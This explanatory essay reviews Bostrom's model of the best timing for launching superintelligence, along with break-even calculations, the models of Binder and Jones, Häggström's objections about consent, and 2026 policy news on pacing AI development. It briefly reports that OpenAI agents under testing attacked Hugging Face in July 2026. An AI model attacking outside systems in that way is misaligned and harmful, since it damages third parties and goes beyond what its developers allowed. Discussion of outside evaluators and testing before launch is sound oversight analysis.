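| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
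| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table misprints the 31 years as 14, an error a reader found by recalculating the figure.) Delays are longest when safety research is slow but useful, because very fast research is soon finished and there is no reason to wait for research that achieves nothing.

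The best launch date also depends on a person's age and health. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the same formula gives a wait of about four years for somebody with 60 years left to live, eight months for the average person, and no wait for somebody with ten years left. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to people who are worse off generally favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

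He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can examine it directly and use it to help with the work. In one of his scenarios, developers take five years to build the system, and its risk falls by 10% a year as they do. The risk then falls by about 30% in the next 3.6 months and by 25% in the following year.

If the risk starts at 20%, it falls to about 12% by the time the system is ready, and a 3.6-month pause lowers it to 8%. But if people could build the system immediately, Bostrom calculates that they should do so and then wait 1.3 years. They would launch four years earlier, at a risk of about 10%. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that people should reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it.

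The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which nobody has yet measured. It also depends on a system being fairly safe while developers are still testing it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time, so a pause before release can carry its own AI risk. Bostrom finds that the best pause is shorter if background dangers rise during it. If the danger came from the unreleased system itself, it might be better to pause before building it.

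He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, a temporary ban might become permanent, or better chips and algorithms might accumulate and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends. He most favours a leading company using its lead to take precautions, but notes that leads now last only a few months. He says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

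### A break-even for waiting one year

A simpler calculation shows what a single year of safety research would have to achieve. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of humanity. Suppose a successful launch would end those deaths at once. Waiting a year then saves lives on balance when:

chance of survival next year × (1 − 0.0075) > chance of survival now

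The chance of survival has to rise by a little more than 0.75% of its present level.

| Risk of catastrophe now | Risk must fall within a year to below | Share of the risk that safety work must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.6% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 3% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 14% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 75% |

Much of the disagreement about delay is about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% should wait a year if the work done in that time would remove a thirtieth of the risk, while someone who thinks it is below 0.75% should not wait even if doing so would remove all of it.

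This break-even favours waiting more than Bostrom's table does, because he sets the yearly death rate at 2.5%. That constant rate gives 40 years of remaining life, but most people die old, so far fewer die in the next year than his model implies. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, putting 0.75% into his formula raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. The 11-year figure is too high, because today's population will age during the delay and its death rate will rise. Still, the first few years of a delay would do much less harm than his table suggests.

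The assumption that deaths would stop at once matters less than it seems. If treatments took five years to reach patients, a year's delay would postpone them from the fifth year to the sixth, and would still lead to about a year's worth of additional deaths. The share of deaths that superintelligence could prevent matters much more. If it could prevent only half, the break-even would fall to about 0.38%.

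Narrower AI could also reduce the harm that delaying superintelligence does to people alive today. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, found without superintelligence, that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. With that treatment, a 50-year wait would harm existing people no more than a wait of less than ten years would without it. He thinks AI just short of superintelligence is unlikely to bring medical progress on that scale quickly, because clinical trials and worldwide supply take time.

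### When future generations count

If future generations count, the deaths of people alive today are a small part of what could be lost. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares that background risk with the risk of launching AGI. In this model, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background risk lowers the chance of surviving until then.

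Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, and the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. By Binder's rule, the best delay is about 29 years, when the AI risk has fallen below 1%. Bostrom's formula gives eight months for the same AI risk. If safety work removed only 2% of the risk each year, Binder's rule would allow a launch at a risk of nearly 5%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warns that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept even more. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* similarly concludes, without the formula, that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is dangerous compared with other risks, and to raise it if not.

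People can give some weight to future generations without caring equally about everyone who might ever live. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every delay in the table rose to at least four years.

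### Charles Jones on growth and extinction

In "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a hypothetical AI that makes incomes grow 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop using it at any time, after which the danger ends and incomes stay where they are.

If another year of AI brings 10% more income and a 1% chance of losing everything, it is worth having as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' income (10% divided by 1%). Jones puts the value of a year of life today at about six years' income. Life becomes worth more in dollars as people get richer, so at some point they should stop using AI. How soon depends on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to them.

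| How well-being depends on income | Years of AI before stopping | Rise in income | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the logarithm of income | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Extra income loses value faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In the second row, money can do only a limited amount of good, so these people should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, even if AI would make them infinitely rich overnight.

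People would accept a higher risk of extinction if AI could lengthen their lives, because an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer. If AI permanently halved everyone's yearly risk of death, life expectancy would double, and someone who cared only about life expectancy would accept any risk of extinction below 50%. Bostrom notes that the risk people would tolerate in Jones's model rises greatly once AI can reduce mortality.

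Wealth from automating ordinary work is a weak reason to risk extinction, unless the benefit of extra income declines unusually slowly as people get richer. Medical discovery is a much stronger one. But if narrower systems could make most of the same medical discoveries, the strongest reason for taking the risk would largely disappear.

In "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?" (2025), Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If AI is at least as dangerous, spending a similar amount to reduce its risk could be worthwhile even for people who care only about those alive now. Such spending could also shorten a delay if more money would speed up safety research.

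### Consent and what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient decides whether to have surgery, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for everybody. Häggström accepts that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Replying to a similar comment online, Bostrom said that one can work out the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but the surgery analogy still lacks one of its most important features, the patient's consent.

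Häggström also doubts that most people want what the model maximises. He thinks someone offered a chance to live to 1,000 in exchange for a large risk of extinction in 2030 would refuse, even if the risk were only 1%. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, points out that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, including happy lives for their children and a world that does not end.

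Another reader noticed that in the first model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors get 1,400 years each. Almost anyone would call the second outcome monstrous. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. He also said online that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but was exploring its implications because it might be part of a better view.

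One commenter in the discussion defended the view by arguing that people show little concern for the distant future in how they save, vote or decide whether to have children. But people can care less about future people without being indifferent to extinction, and the reader's recalculation with a 10% sacrifice shows that even partial concern can add years to the best delay.

Several readers also objected that Bostrom treats superintelligence as nearly the only way to live much longer. They mentioned ordinary ageing research and cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait. He thinks cryonics may already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for it. He models the case where waiting does less harm as a separate scenario and doesn't estimate how likely it is,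 so his main results may overstate the harm of delay.

### The argument over pace in 2026

Early in 2026, Häggström counted Amodei with Bostrom among those arguing for speed, because he took Amodei to be insisting in "The Adolescence of Technology" that the only way forward was to keep making AI more capable. In September, Amodei proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these proposals on its own. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development" (2026).

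Outside evaluators could make a delay more useful, though they would not slow anything down by themselves. Bostrom finds that when the danger is uncertain, launching soon if tests go well and waiting if they go badly is better than fixing a launch date. This works only if the tests can reveal the danger and somebody is willing to act on a bad result. An evaluator who does not profit from the launch is more likely to report a bad result honestly.

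AI companies have shown they can pause training briefly. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face (Axios, "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face," 2026). Pausing for years would be much harder, because a company that paused alone would soon lose its lead.

Others want to go much further than pacing. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement in favour of banning superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. That condition resembles Häggström's demand for consent. Work on narrower scientific tools could continue under either proposal, though a ban on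 research into algorithms might slow it too.

Opponents of slowing down include Mark Zuckerberg, who implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns," 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, "Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution," 2026). Their position is stronger if the risk is small, because a delay then breaks even only if safety research removes most of the risk within a year.

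On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee. These measures concern how companies supervise their systems more than how fast they build them. A few days earlier, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Bostrom suggests that if neither country had a clear lead as dangerous systems approached, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.
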